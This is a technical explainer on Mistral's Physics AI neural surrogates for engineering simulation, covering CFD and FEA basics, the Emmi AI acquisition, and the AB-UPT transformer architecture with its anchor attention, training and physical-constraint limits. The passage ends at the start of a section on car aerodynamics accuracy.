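# Mistral's Physics AI: How Learned Models Predict Engineering Simulations in Seconds

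## Engineering simulation and Mistral's May 2026 announcement

The French artificial intelligence company Mistral uses the name Physics AI for a line of neural networks that predict physical behaviour, such as the flow of air around a wing or the deformation of a car body. Engineers normally calculate these things with a solver, a program that computes numerical solutions to the governing equations and may need hours or days for a single design. Mistral's networks learn from earlier solver results and then predict the result for a new design, typically in seconds on one graphics processor (GPU). Mistral presented Physics AI on 27 May 2026, eight days after news broke that it was buying Emmi AI, the Austrian company whose researchers had built most of the line.

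To get this speed, somebody must first run conventional simulations and train a network on them, and the network's predictions only approximate what the solver would have computed. How useful this is depends on how large the errors are, how much computing the training data requires, and how often an engineer still has to go back to the solver. These factors are easier to judge with some knowledge of how a solver works.

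### From a wing's shape to its lift and drag

Engineers may want to know how much lift and drag an aircraft wing produces at 0.85 times the speed of sound (Mach 0.85) and a two-degree angle of attack, which is the wing's tilt against the oncoming air. They use computational fluid dynamics (CFD), the numerical simulation of flowing gases and liquids, to find out.

The job starts with a drawing from a computer-aided design (CAD) program, which stores the wing as a set of smoothly curved faces. *Fluid Intelligence* (Ashton, Brandstetter and Mishra, 2025), a paper by researchers from the chip maker NVIDIA, Emmi AI and ETH Zurich, explains that a solver needs a watertight surface, with no gaps and no faces that cut through each other. Raw CAD models rarely meet that standard, and repairing one by hand can take weeks. Automatic "shrink-wrapping" tools instead stretch a new surface over the old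 one, which saves labour but changes the shape slightly.

Next, software builds a mesh by filling the air around the wing with small cells. The cells are smallest where the flow changes most abruptly, in the thin layer of slowed air along the skin and around shock waves. Modern industrial meshes have hundreds of millions to billions of cells, but wing simulations for training neural networks can be much smaller. *AB-UPT for Automotive and Aerospace Applications* (Alkin, Kurle and colleagues, 2025) uses SHIFT-Wing, a set of 1,698 aircraft simulations from the software company Luminary Cloud. Each has about 3 million points on the aircraft's surface and 6 million in the air around it. The set covers angles of attack from 0 to 4 degrees at Mach 0.5 and Mach 0.85, so the wing in this example would fall within its range.

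The engineer now sets the boundary conditions, which are the conditions imposed on the simulation. Far from the wing, the air arrives at a given speed and angle. At the wing's surface, it sticks to the skin. Each run covers only one set of conditions, and a database that covers everything an aircraft may meet in flight can involve hundreds or thousands of such sets.

The job then goes to a computing cluster. In every cell, the solver must find the air's velocity and pressure and, at this speed, its density and temperature too. For a steady flow, it starts from a rough guess. It checks each cell for imbalances, where the mass, momentum or energy flowing in does not match what flows out, then corrects all the cells together and checks again. Each round of corrections requires solving an enormous system of linear equations, which takes up most of the computing time. The run ends when the imbalances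 are close to zero.

What comes out is a set of fields, physical quantities with a value at every point: pressure and friction over the skin, pressure and velocity throughout the air. To get the total force on the wing, software adds up the contributions of every patch of the surface:

F = ∮ ( −(p − p∞) n + τ ) dS

Here p is the pressure on the patch and p∞ is the pressure far away. The arrow n points straight out of the surface, and τ is the friction along it. The part of F along the oncoming air is the drag, and the part at right angles to it is the lift. Dividing either one by ½ρv²A (air density ρ, speed v, a reference area A) gives a coefficient that engineers can compare between designs of different sizes. Engineers often reduce a run that may have produced terabytes of raw data to these two coefficients, but they can still use the fields to see where on the wing the drag comes from.

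### Why turbulence is expensive

The balance that the solver enforces in each cell comes from the Navier–Stokes equations. For a fluid of constant density they read:

ρ ( ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u ) = −∇p + μ∇²u + f

∇·u = 0

The first line is Newton's second law for a small parcel of fluid. The left side is the parcel's density times its acceleration, where u is the velocity. The right side adds up the forces: the push from high pressure towards low, the friction between neighbouring layers moving at different speeds (μ is the viscosity), and any outside force f, such as gravity. The second line means that as much fluid leaves any small region as enters it. Alkin, Bleeker and colleagues (2025) point out in *AB-UPT* that this version suits cars because air hardly compresses at road speeds. At Mach 0.85 air does compress, and the solver needs a fuller version in which density varies and energy has its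 own equation.

The difficulty comes from the term (u·∇)u, which describes how the flow carries its own velocity along. The Reynolds number measures the ratio of this effect to friction, and it is very large for cars and aircraft. When the effect far outweighs friction, the flow becomes turbulent, and large eddies break up into smaller and smaller ones until friction turns their motion into heat.

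In principle, a solver could follow every eddy if its mesh were fine enough to resolve the smallest ones and its time steps were short enough to match. Ashton and colleagues estimate that the computation required grows with the cube of the Reynolds number, so a tenfold increase in that number requires a thousand times as much computation. Even the largest supercomputers cannot run such a simulation for complex shapes at realistic Reynolds numbers.

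Engineers therefore approximate, and the common method that needs the least computing is RANS (Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes). RANS splits every quantity into an average and a fluctuation and solves only for the average. The fluctuations still affect the average flow, through an extra term that the averaged equations cannot determine. A turbulence model has to supply this term, usually by treating turbulence as if it were additional viscosity. RANS is the industrial standard because companies can afford to run it. It is least reliable where the flow separates, meaning that air detaches from the surface and leaves a churning wake, as it does behind the blunt rear of a car.

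Large-eddy simulation (LES) computes the big eddies as they move and models only the small ones. It handles separation better than RANS but takes orders of magnitude more computation, much of it for the tiny eddies close to the surface. Hybrid RANS-LES avoids that part of the computation by using RANS in the thin region along the surface and LES everywhere else. According to Alkin and colleagues, the hybrid method is the most faithful kind of CFD that carmakers run routinely.

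Two public collections of car simulations illustrate the effect of this difference in computation. DrivAerML contains 487 hybrid RANS-LES simulations on meshes of 140 or 160 million cells (published counts differ), while DrivAerNet++ contains 8,000 RANS simulations on meshes of 23 million cells. Both start from the same open reference car, the DrivAer. Yet when Ashton and colleagues compared drag coefficients for the one body style the collections share, the values only partly overlapped. The simulations differ in turbulence model and mesh, and only one collection has rotating wheels. They conclude that industrial CFD has no universal equation, because each turbulence model means a different system to solve. The choices made in the simulations therefore also affect what a network trained on them learns.

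### The same job for structures

Finite element analysis (FEA) simulates how solid objects respond to forces. In the wing example, the pressure field from the CFD run becomes a load on the structure, and the mesh divides the wing's metal or composite into small elements. The solver calculates how far each corner of each element must move for the internal forces of the stretched and bent material to balance the load. It then uses the stretching of each element to calculate the stress, which the engineer uses to judge whether the part will hold. A car crash is harder to simulate because metal folds permanently and parts strike one another, so the solver has to advance through the impact in very small time steps.

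Mistral (2026) describes the same workflow for computational fluid dynamics (CFD) and finite element analysis (FEA), which it calls FEM (finite element method). Engineers prepare the CAD geometry, mesh it, set the boundary conditions, queue the job on a cluster and wait. Mistral puts the wait at "hours to weeks of compute time per design variant", but it doesn't name the solver, mesh or cluster behind that figure, and it is selling the alternative. The lower end is consistent with Ashton and colleagues, who also say that a conventional simulation takes many hours. The same paper notes that CFD solvers rewritten for GPUs typically run about ten times faster than before, so the conventional baseline for judging a neural network's speed is also improving.

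Mistral's commercial argument is that waiting for simulations limits engineers to a handful of designs when they would like to try thousands, and many teams settle for a design that is good enough.

### Surrogate models

A surrogate model is a fast approximation of a slow calculation. Engineers used surrogates long before today's AI, often as simple formulas fitted to a few dozen results. Mistral's surrogates are neural networks, which have millions of adjustable numbers (parameters) and can predict a whole field rather than a single drag value.

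During training, the network receives the shape and boundary conditions of a finished simulation and predicts a quantity such as the pressure at several thousand points. Software computes the average error between the prediction and the solver's values, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error, and repeats the process with the next simulation. For one set of roughly 2,000 simulated sport utility vehicles, Alkin and colleagues made 400,000 such updates. They trained on 80 percent of the simulations, used 10 percent as a validation set for checks during development, and held out the other 10 percent as a test set. The test set matters most to a buyer because a network can do well on cases it has seen and badly on new ones.

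After training, the parameters stay fixed and the network can make predictions for new designs, a stage called inference. The network turns the wing's shape into a field in a single pass through its layers, without the solver's repeated guessing and correcting. Ashton and colleagues put the time at under a second on a modest GPU. They add that many surrogates accept the bare shape or a mesh of its surface, so the engineer can skip the slow step of meshing the air. If the engineer needs only lift and drag, the surrogate can save further computation by predicting just the surface fields, since both depend on those alone. A solver has to compute the surrounding air to get the same surface fields.

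Users of these learned models give up certainty that the values they get are right. Press coverage has sometimes misdescribed this loss. The Next Web's *Mistral buys Vienna's Emmi AI to put physics into its industrial pitch* (2026) calls it "a controlled loss of resolution", but resolution is hardly the problem, because some of these networks can return a value at any point the user chooses.

The name Physics AI can also mislead, because a standard surrogate contains no Navier–Stokes equations. It learns patterns from examples, and its predictions may violate conservation laws unless its designers build those laws in. Physics-informed neural networks do include the governing equations in the training objective, which penalizes predictions that violate them. Ashton and colleagues report that nobody has yet applied this approach successfully to complex, large-scale problems such as the airflow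 around a vehicle. Mistral's models are data-driven, so the simulations they learn from limit their accuracy. A network trained on RANS results can't match reality more closely than RANS does, however much data it gets.

### Tokens and attention

The aerodynamics models in this line are transformers, the type of network also used in chatbots. A transformer processes its input as tokens, which are lists of numbers. In a language model, each token represents a word or word fragment from a fixed vocabulary, whereas in a flow model it represents a point or small region on the wing or in the air. The numbers in a flow model's token can take any value.

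Air at the trailing edge of a wing behaves as it does partly because of the shape of the leading edge, so the tokens have to exchange information. They do this through attention, which takes a few steps of arithmetic. From each token the network computes three new lists: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it multiplies that token's query with the key of every token, entry by entry, and adds up the products, which gives one score per pair. A function named softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1; scores of 2 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. The update is the average of all the values under those weights. For all tokens at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the formula is

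softmax( QKᵀ / √d ) V

where d is the length of the lists, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with that length. Training determines how the network forms the three lists, and so which parts of the shape end up influencing which parts of the flow.

Self-attention lets tokens in the same group exchange information, while cross-attention lets one group take in information from another. For example, tokens that represent points in the air might take in information from tokens that describe the wing's shape.

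Much of the engineering in this field aims to reduce the computation that self-attention requires. Self-attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the number of tokens quadruples the computation. A mesh of 140 million cells, with one token per cell, would require about 20 quadrillion comparisons in each layer. AB-UPT, the aerodynamics model that Mistral cites most prominently, avoids this by letting only a small sample of points exchange information freely.

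### Emmi AI and the acquisition

Mistral bought Emmi AI when the company was about a year and a half old. Johannes Brandstetter, Dennis Just and Miks Mikelsons founded it in December 2024 as a spin-off from Johannes Kepler University Linz and the Austrian AI company NXAI, according to Invest in Austria's *Mistral AI acquires Austrian AI startup Emmi AI* (2026). In April 2025 it raised €15 million, which Emmi AI says was the largest seed round of any Austrian start-up.

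On 19 May 2026, Emmi AI (2026) announced its acquisition by Mistral. Mistral (2026) stated on 23 May that it had entered into "a definitive agreement" to acquire the company. Both put the team at more than 30 researchers and engineers, who were to join Mistral that month, while Invest in Austria counts around 35. The deal gives Mistral an office in Linz. Brandstetter, Emmi AI's chief scientist and a professor at the university there, becomes Mistral's vice president in charge of AI for science.

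Emmi AI's own announcement gives Linz as the company's origin, as does APA-OTS's *Hattmannsdorfer und Pröll* (2026), a press release the Austrian economics ministry issued in July after two government members visited the firm. Some press reports placed the company in Vienna.

Neither side disclosed the price. French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI Buys Vienna's Emmi AI In +€300M Bid* cites unnamed sources for a figure close to €300 million in cash and stock, and Invest in Austria cites insiders who put it in the hundreds of millions. The two reports are compatible but unconfirmed. Emmi AI had about 30 employees and had raised one funding round, so a price in that range would mean that Mistral was paying mainly for people and research.

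### The two posts of 27 May 2026

Mistral published two posts on the same day, one for customers and one about research. In the customer post, it defines Physics AI as models that learn from the results of physics solvers. Given a shape and its boundary conditions, or in some cases measurements, these models predict "full physical fields in a single forward pass", which takes seconds on one GPU. A forward pass is one trip through the network's layers, the inference step described above. Predicting full fields is the harder requirement, because the model must predict the pressure everywhere on the wing as well as the lift.

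Mistral then sets out three things that Physics AI is not.

Mistral expects its models to take over "the vast majority of design-loop iterations" and reserves conventional solvers for verification and edge cases. The post gives no iteration counts to support "vast majority". It also doesn't mention that solvers are needed to produce the training data.

Mistral is fair to say that its Physics AI is also not a language model trained on simulation data, although both kinds of model use attention. Ashton and colleagues explain the difference under the heading "CFD is not language". A language model learns to predict the next token from a fixed vocabulary, whereas a flow model takes in and returns continuous quantities, and its training penalises the distance between its output and the solver's. A language model can also usually infer from a text's style whether it comes from an encyclopedia or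 an internet forum, but a flow model cannot infer from a car's shape whether the training simulation used RANS or LES. A flow model trained on both therefore needs the simulation type as an explicit input.

The third disclaimer is that Physics AI is not a regression on a single geometry, and that one model should serve "an entire design family". This disclaimer matters most commercially, because a network that needed new training data for every part would save little. The research evidence for it is mixed. When Alkin and colleagues trained a single network on two body styles of the same sport utility vehicle, estate and fastback, it predicted both better than separate networks did. When they added quarter-scale versions of the same cars and gave the network the scale as an input, training became unstable, so they continued with only the full-size cars. A design family can evidently be narrower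 than an engineer would expect. Ashton and colleagues call generalisation a key open question and observe that most industrially relevant studies have used small datasets, each for one use case and one simulation setup.

Mistral also lists applications from crashworthiness to chip cooling and states that "the same model class" transfers across them after retraining or fine-tuning on the relevant physics. This claim is about the network's design and does not mean that a model trained on wings can predict a crash.

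The customer post offers no product model to download. A crash model, Crashtral, came later. Dotson's *Mistral introduces Crashtral to bring physics AI simulations to automotive engineering* (2026) covered its announcement on 3 December 2026, and Mistral plans to release the weights (the trained parameters) in January 2027. The customer post also has no accuracy table, so readers who want to know how large the errors are have to turn to the second post, Mistral's *Physics AI research that's shaping the industry* (2026), which lists seven papers and describes each in a sentence or two.

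The oldest paper, from February 2024, introduces the Universal Physics Transformer (UPT), a general framework for learning simulations, which AB-UPT later built on. *NeuralDEM*, from November 2024, covers industrial processes such as fluidised bed reactors, in which gas stirs a mass of solid particles. Both appeared before Emmi AI was founded. *AB-UPT* followed in 2025, with cars as its test case, and an October 2025 report extended it to Luminary Cloud's SUVs and aircraft. *GyroSwin*, also from October 2025, predicts turbulence in the plasma of fusion reactors. *Fluid Intelligence* estimates what a general-purpose model for CFD would cost to build, and presents no new surrogate. The latest, *Going with the Speed of Sound*, from December 2025, contributes around 30,000 simulations of wings at close to the speed of sound.

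Five of the seven entries link to public code, so outsiders can check at least part of the work. The results come largely from the people who built the models, and most measure agreement with a solver rather than with wind tunnel measurements. Only AB-UPT also appears in the customer post, where Mistral cites it as evidence that these architectures now work at industrial scale.

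## How the aerodynamics model computes a flow field

AB-UPT (Anchored-Branched Universal Physics Transformer) takes points on the surface of a car or aircraft as input. It returns the pressure and friction on that surface, and the pressure and velocity of the surrounding air, at any positions the user chooses. Most of its design follows from the need to pass information between distant parts of the flow without comparing every point with every other.

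*NeuralCFD* (Bleeker, Dorfer and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the AB-UPT paper, describes an earlier network called GP-UPT. By the third version, Emmi AI's researchers had replaced the network and changed the title. The paper appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, according to Emmi AI's *AB-UPT Sets New Benchmarks Across Major CFD Datasets* (2025). *NeuralCFD* observes that about 27 design parameters can describe a wide range of conventional cars, yet simulating a single car may need hundreds of millions of cells. Because the input is so much simpler than the output, the researchers use separate parts of the network to encode the shape and to predict the flow.

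### The Universal Physics Transformer and supernode pooling

AB-UPT builds on the Universal Physics Transformer (UPT), a single architecture designed to handle many kinds of simulation (Alkin, Fürst and colleagues, 2024, *Universal Physics Transformers*). In UPT, an encoder compresses the input into a fixed number of tokens, an "approximator" advances those tokens to a later time, and a decoder turns them into physical values at any position.

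The encoder starts with supernode pooling, which condenses a large cloud of points into a much smaller set of tokens:

1. The network converts each point's coordinates into a longer list of numbers.
2. It picks some of the points at random. These are the supernodes.
3. For each supernode, a small network processes all the points within a fixed radius and combines the results into one token.

Information flows only towards the supernodes, so this step avoids comparing every point with every other point. In one pipe-flow experiment, the meshes had between 29,000 and 59,000 points. UPT condensed them into 2,048 supernodes, applied self-attention among them, and then compressed them into 512 tokens. Self-attention among 59,000 points takes about 3.5 billion comparisons per layer, compared with about 260,000 for 512 tokens.

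The model picks supernodes at random from the mesh points, so more of them fall where the mesh is finest, which is also where the flow changes most abruptly. This helps the network and requires no rule for where to place supernodes.

UPT's decoder is a single layer of cross-attention. It computes a query from the position where the user wants a prediction, compares that query with the keys of the 512 tokens, and averages the tokens' values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. The positions do not affect one another, so the user can request predictions at as many as needed.

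This compact decoder was too weak for detailed flows around cars. The *AB-UPT* paper tests UPT on AhmedML, a set of 500 hybrid RANS-LES simulations of simple car-like blocks. It measures accuracy with the relative L2 error, which is the square root of the summed squared errors divided by the square root of the summed squares of the solver's values. UPT's error was 4.4 percent for surface pressure but 37 percent for vorticity, which describes how fast and in which direction the air spins at each point. The researchers attributed the high vorticity error to the decoder, since nearly all the computation went into encoding. When they made the decoder as large as the encoder, the vorticity error fell to 15 percent.

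Removing the encoder lets all the output points exchange information directly, as in a plain transformer. This change reduced the vorticity error to 6.8 percent but increased the time to predict one full mesh from 0.2 seconds to 163 seconds. AB-UPT keeps that accuracy and recovers most of the lost speed.

### The geometry, surface and volume branches

AB-UPT divides the computation among three branches. It has no approximator because its car and wing models predict one fixed field per design, with no time steps to advance through.

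The geometry branch encodes the shape. For DrivAerML, a set of car simulations, it takes about 64,000 points on the car's surface and pools them into 16,384 supernodes. The researchers changed the pooling so that the small network receives each point's offset from its supernode instead of the two absolute positions. This lets the network learn a local pattern, such as a sharp edge, once and apply it anywhere on the car. The branch then adds the supernode's absolute position, and a single self-attention block combines information from distant parts of the shape. The resulting tokens describe only the shape.

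The surface and volume branches predict the flow. Their tokens start as bare positions, on the car's skin or in the air around it, and pass through 12 blocks. In each block, an attention step gathers information from other tokens and a small network then processes every token separately. Both steps add their result to the token instead of replacing it. For DrivAerML the order is as follows:

- In block 1, each surface or volume token gathers information about the shape from the geometry tokens.
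- In blocks 2 to 5, the tokens alternate between self-attention within their own branch and cross-attention to the other branch.
- In blocks 6 to 12, the branches work separately, each with its own parameters.
- A final layer converts each surface token into four numbers (pressure and three components of friction) and each volume token into seven (pressure, three components of velocity and three of vorticity).

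The two branches exchange information by swapping their keys and values. Each surface token's query is compared with the volume tokens' keys, and the surface token receives a weighted average of the volume tokens' values. The volume tokens do the same in the other direction. Both branches use the same number of tokens in training, so the exchange takes no more computation than self-attention would. The branches need this exchange because the surface and the air affect each other. The shape of a car's rear determines the wake behind it, which in turn changes the pressure on the rear.

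The network uses the geometry tokens only once, in block 1. Moving this step to the middle of the network raised the test loss on DrivAerML by 5 percent, and repeating it at the end brought no improvement. According to Emmi AI's code documentation, however, users can add more such blocks.

Removing the geometry branch raised the loss by only about 3.5 percent, so its contribution to accuracy is modest. The branch is more useful in practice because it encodes the shape separately, which lets a user supply the shape as one set of points and request predictions at another. A version of the model can therefore be trained to work from a CAD surface without the solver's mesh.

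### Anchor attention

The plain transformer was slow because every point exchanged information with many others. AB-UPT restricts this exchange to a small random sample, the anchor points. The other positions where the user wants a value are query points, which only receive information from the anchors.

The word "query" has two meanings here. A query point is a position in space, while the query in the attention formula is one of the three lists that the network computes for every token. With A for anchors and P for query points, the two updates are:

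anchors: softmax( Q_A K_Aᵀ / √d ) V_A

query points: softmax( Q_P K_Aᵀ / √d ) V_A

The first line is ordinary self-attention among the anchors. The second line uses the same keys and values, K_A and V_A, so no query point receives information from another. Each row of Q_P belongs to one query point, and softmax works on each row separately. Adding a million query points therefore adds a million rows and leaves the existing ones unchanged. The same parameters produce the lists for anchors and query points, so the network needs no separate decoder for the extra positions.

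The saving is easy to calculate for a mesh with 140 million points in the air. The number of pairs that each attention layer has to compare is:

| Comparison | Calculation | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Every point with every other | (1.4 × 10⁸)² | about 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| 16,000 anchors with one another | (1.6 × 10⁴)² | about 2.6 × 10⁸ |
| 140 million query points with 16,000 anchors | 1.4 × 10⁸ × 1.6 × 10⁴ | about 2.2 × 10¹² |

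Anchor attention thus needs almost 9,000 times fewer comparisons than full attention. Nearly all of the remaining comparisons are between query points and anchors, and their number grows only in proportion to the number of query points. The model can also process the query points in batches, because no batch depends on another. This is how a single GPU can handle the 9 million surface cells and 140 million volume cells that Mistral cites.

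Each query point passes through the same blocks as the anchors and collects information from all of them, so the network can predict detail between anchors. On AhmedML, the researchers compared anchor attention with a simpler method that predicts values only at the anchors and interpolates each query point as a weighted average of the three nearest. Anchor attention had a mean squared error 2.5 times lower for surface pressure, 10 times lower for velocity and 14 times lower for vorticity.

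The predictions still depend on which points the software randomly draws as anchors. The researchers averaged their benchmark results over ten evaluation runs to reduce this and other random variation.

More anchors improve accuracy, but with diminishing returns. On DrivAerML, going from about 4,000 to 8,000 anchors in training reduced the test loss by 8 percent, while going from 32,000 to 64,000 reduced it by 2 percent. Users can improve accuracy further by adding anchors after training. However, the computation needed for self-attention among the anchors grows with the square of their number, which could become a problem for flows that need far more of them. Letting anchors exchange information only within local groups might reduce this problem. The researchers tested such a network on a small set of car simulations, and its pressure error was 5.3 percent, compared with 4.8 percent for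 AB-UPT.

Better anchor placement might also reduce the number of anchors needed. In AB-UPT, anchors normally follow the density of the solver's mesh. In *Function-Space Transformer with Adaptive Anchors* (Sang and Rooshenas, 2026), the network instead predicts anchor positions from the input, so anchors can cluster around a sharp front wherever it appears. The paper's flow experiments use two standard test problems, the Burgers equation and Darcy flow, which are far smaller than a car simulation. It is not yet known whether the idea would help at industrial scale.

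### What each change contributed

The researchers added the parts of AB-UPT one at a time and measured the effect on AhmedML. Each row in this table includes the changes in the rows above it. Errors are relative L2, in percent, and the last column gives the time to predict one full mesh.

| Design | Surface pressure | Velocity | Vorticity | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original UPT | 4.38 | 3.20 | 37.13 | 0.2 |
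| Larger decoder | 4.25 | 2.73 | 15.03 | 1.4 |
| Plain transformer, no encoder | 3.41 | 2.09 | 6.76 | 163 |
| Anchor attention | 3.41 | 2.09 | 6.76 | 2.6 |
| Separate geometry branch | 3.31 | 2.09 | 6.64 | 2.5 |
| Separate surface and volume branches | 3.50 | 2.02 | 6.91 | 1.5 |
| Exchange between the branches | 3.35 | 2.08 | 6.76 | 1.5 |
| Own final blocks for each branch | 3.01 | 1.90 | 6.52 | 1.5 |

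Most of the accuracy comes from the plain transformer, and anchor attention makes it about 60 times faster. Adding anchor attention leaves the errors unchanged because the researchers trained on anchors only, and a network with only anchors is a plain transformer. The later changes matter less for accuracy, though splitting the branches also shortened training.

The exchange between branches helped less consistently than its physical motivation suggests. On AhmedML, it improved the pressure and vorticity predictions but made velocity slightly worse. On the more realistic cars of DrivAerML, it left the pressure error almost unchanged (4.23 percent before, 4.24 after) and raised the vorticity error from 32.6 to 35.8 percent. Giving each branch its own final blocks had a clearer benefit on DrivAerML, reducing the pressure error to 3.82 percent.

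### Training on samples of a simulation

The DrivAerML experiments used 400 simulations for training, 34 for validation and 50 for the held-out test set. For each update, the software takes one training simulation and draws 16,384 random points from its surface and another 16,384 from the air. All of them serve as anchors. The network's predictions for these points come to about 180,000 numbers. The loss is their mean squared error:

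L = (1/M) Σ (ŷ − y)²

Here ŷ is a prediction, y is the solver's value and M is the number of values. Before training, the researchers rescale each quantity to have an average of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. Otherwise, quantities with large numerical values, such as pressure in pascals, would dominate the sum. They also put vorticity on a logarithmic scale.

For their later models of sport utility vehicles and aircraft, Alkin and colleagues switched to the mean absolute error, which averages |ŷ − y|. An error ten times larger then counts ten times as much, rather than a hundred times as it would if squared, so a few badly predicted points have less influence on training. These models also have separate parameters for the surface and volume branches throughout, which roughly doubles the number of parameters but not the computation.

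Training on DrivAerML goes through the 400 simulations 500 times, for a total of 200,000 updates. Each time the software uses a simulation, it draws new points. One draw covers about one in 8,500 of the volume points, and 500 draws together cover at most about 6 percent. The network can still learn the flow from such sparse samples because, unlike a solver, it does not have to calculate each cell from its immediate neighbours. In the researchers' tests, accuracy levelled off at a resolution well below that of the solver's mesh.

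Resampling also protects against overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and then does badly on new ones. The network almost never receives the same combination of points twice, so it cannot rely on a fixed set of positions. In this sense, a few hundred simulations can supply hundreds of thousands of different training examples.

These examples still come from only 400 cars, and new samples of a known flow contain no information about how the air would move around a different shape. In the experiments, test accuracy kept improving as the researchers added more simulations. But using more points per car no longer made up for the lack of cars at about 131,000 anchors, when the error on the training cars continued to fall while the error on the test cars rose.

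Training on anchors alone creates a small mismatch with later use, when most predictions are for query points. On DrivAerML, the loss was 0.37 percent higher at query points than at anchors. Including query points in training almost removed this gap but made each update take about 70 percent longer, so the researchers trained on anchors alone in most experiments. They can't do this when the anchors come from a CAD surface, because the solver has no values at those positions. Instead, they have to compute the loss at query points on the solver's mesh.

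### How the angle of attack enters

The input described so far contains only positions. Positions are enough when every simulation uses the same air speed and direction, as in the sport utility vehicle simulations, where the air always arrives at 30 metres per second. The wing simulations vary the angle of attack, which changes the flow around a given wing, so the network must receive the angle as a separate input.

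Alkin and colleagues supply it through a method from image-generating transformers, which UPT had already used for inflow speed and time. The network turns the angle α into three lists of numbers for each step it controls: a scale s, a shift b and a gate g. If h is a token and F is either the attention step or the small network that follows it, the update becomes:

h ← h + g(α) ⊙ F( s(α) ⊙ norm(h) + b(α) )

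The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and norm(h) is the token rescaled to a standard range. The scale and shift change the step's input, and the gate controls how much of the step's output the network adds to the token. Where a gate entry is zero, the step leaves the matching entry of the token unchanged. Training determines how the three lists depend on the angle.

This happens in every block of the surface and volume branches. The geometry branch does not receive the angle, which makes sense because the wing's shape does not change with it. The researchers also tried supplying the Mach number so that one network could cover both Mach 0.5 and Mach 0.85. This brought no improvement, and they trained a separate network for each speed.

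The angle enters a second time when software calculates lift and drag from the predicted surface fields. The directions of both forces depend on the oncoming air, so they turn with the angle of attack. If F_x is the force along the aircraft's body and F_z is the force upwards from it, then:

drag = F_x cos α + F_z sin α

lift = F_z cos α − F_x sin α

At an angle of attack α of two degrees, sin α is about 0.035, so 3.5 percent of the upward force counts as drag. An airliner's lift is many times its drag, so this contribution is substantial. The calculation uses exact geometry, so any error in the forces comes from the predicted pressure and friction.

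### Deriving vorticity from velocity

The standard AB-UPT predicts vorticity as three separate numbers at each point. Real vorticity has to satisfy a condition that these numbers may violate. It is the curl of the velocity, written ω = ∇ × u. If the velocity has components u₁, u₂ and u₃ along the directions x, y and z, then:

ω = ( ∂u₃/∂y − ∂u₂/∂z, ∂u₁/∂z − ∂u₃/∂x, ∂u₂/∂x − ∂u₁/∂y )

The divergence of a field measures whether more of it leaves a small region than enters. To get the divergence of ω, differentiate its three components by x, y and z respectively, add them up and group the terms by velocity component:

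∇·ω = ( ∂²u₁/∂y∂z − ∂²u₁/∂z∂y ) + ( ∂²u₂/∂z∂x − ∂²u₂/∂x∂z ) + ( ∂²u₃/∂x∂y − ∂²u₃/∂y∂x ) = 0

For a smooth velocity field, the order of differentiation does not matter, so each bracket is zero. Vorticity therefore has no sources or sinks, so the lines that follow the axis of spin cannot start or stop in midair.

Emmi AI's researchers built a variant of AB-UPT that uses this identity to calculate vorticity from its predicted velocity instead of predicting vorticity separately. The identity is then a hard constraint, because the model satisfies it with any set of parameters, including the random ones at the start of training. The penalties in physics-informed networks are soft constraints, which still allow violations.

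The calculation needs to know how the predicted velocity changes from one position to the next. The software gets this by moving each query point a small distance δ forwards and backwards along each axis and comparing the predictions:

∂uᵢ/∂xⱼ ≈ ( uᵢ(x + δeⱼ) − uᵢ(x − δeⱼ) ) / 2δ

Here eⱼ is the unit vector along axis j. The method needs six extra passes through the network, one for each direction along the three axes. It relies on anchor attention, because the predicted velocity at a query point then depends only on that point's position and the anchors. In a plain transformer, moving one point would change the predictions at all the others. The software must also undo the rescaling of positions and velocities, or the derivatives would have the wrong units.

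The finite step slightly weakens the guarantee. The terms cancel exactly, apart from rounding, if the user measures the divergence with the same differences. Exact derivatives leave a small remainder that shrinks with the square of δ.

The researchers first trained this variant on all the fields except vorticity, then fine-tuned it for a shorter period with the derived vorticity added to the loss. The next table compares this variant with direct prediction. The L1 error is like the L2 error but uses absolute values instead of squares, so it gives less weight to the largest errors.

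| Dataset | Method | Vorticity error, L2 (%) | Vorticity error, L1 (%) | Mean absolute divergence (per metre per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AhmedML | Direct | 5.23 | 4.02 | 13.69 |
| AhmedML | Derived from velocity | 5.57 | 4.30 | 0 |
| DrivAerML | Direct | 33.0 | 15.74 | 586.7 |
| DrivAerML | Derived from velocity | 31.39 | 16.16 | 0 |

The constraint removes the spurious sources and sinks but does not consistently make the vorticity more accurate, because a field can satisfy the constraint exactly and still be far from the solver's result. Vorticity was slightly less accurate on AhmedML, and on DrivAerML it was more accurate by one measure and less accurate by the other. Surface pressure and velocity hardly changed on either dataset.

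### Physical laws the network can violate

The variant guarantees that the predicted vorticity has no divergence and matches the predicted velocity. Neither property is a law of motion. The curl of any smooth velocity field has zero divergence, even if no fluid of constant density could follow that field. For example, the field u = (x, y, z) describes air that streams outwards everywhere, as if new air kept appearing at every point. Its curl is zero, so its vorticity has no divergence. But the divergence of the velocity itself is 3, and in a fluid of constant density it must be zero.

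The model therefore does not enforce conservation of mass for a car, which requires the velocity, rather than the vorticity, to have zero divergence (∇·u = 0). In principle, a network could enforce it by predicting some other field and taking the curl of that field as the velocity, because the divergence of a curl is always zero. This would not be enough for an aircraft at Mach 0.85, where air density varies and mass conservation involves density as well as velocity. The wing models do not predict density, so a user would need a further assumption about the air's temperature even to check the mass balance.

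AB-UPT doesn't enforce conservation of momentum either. In a real flow, the drag on a car equals the momentum the car removes from the passing air, once pressure and the forces at the other boundaries are included. An engineer can therefore calculate the drag from either the forces on the surface or the flow around the car and should get the same result. AB-UPT predicts the surface and the surrounding air in separate branches, and nothing forces the two drag values to match. Neither the network nor its loss includes the energy equation, which matters at high speed. The predictions follow these laws only as closely as the network has learned to reproduce solver results that do.

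*CarBench* (2025), a benchmark that compares neural surrogates for cars, lists a divergence-free formulation that "enforces physics consistency" among the features of AB-UPT. The abstract by Alkin and colleagues uses similar wording. Both name vorticity as the example, but a reader could easily take the phrase to mean that the model obeys the equations of fluid flow. The main accuracy comparisons in the *AB-UPT* paper use direct prediction, without the divergence-free constraint. The later models for sport utility vehicles and wings do not predict vorticity, so the formulation does not apply to them.

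## Accuracy on car aerodynamics

To turn AB-UPT's surface predictions into drag and lift, software replaces the force integral from the wing example with a sum over the small faces of the car's surface mesh:

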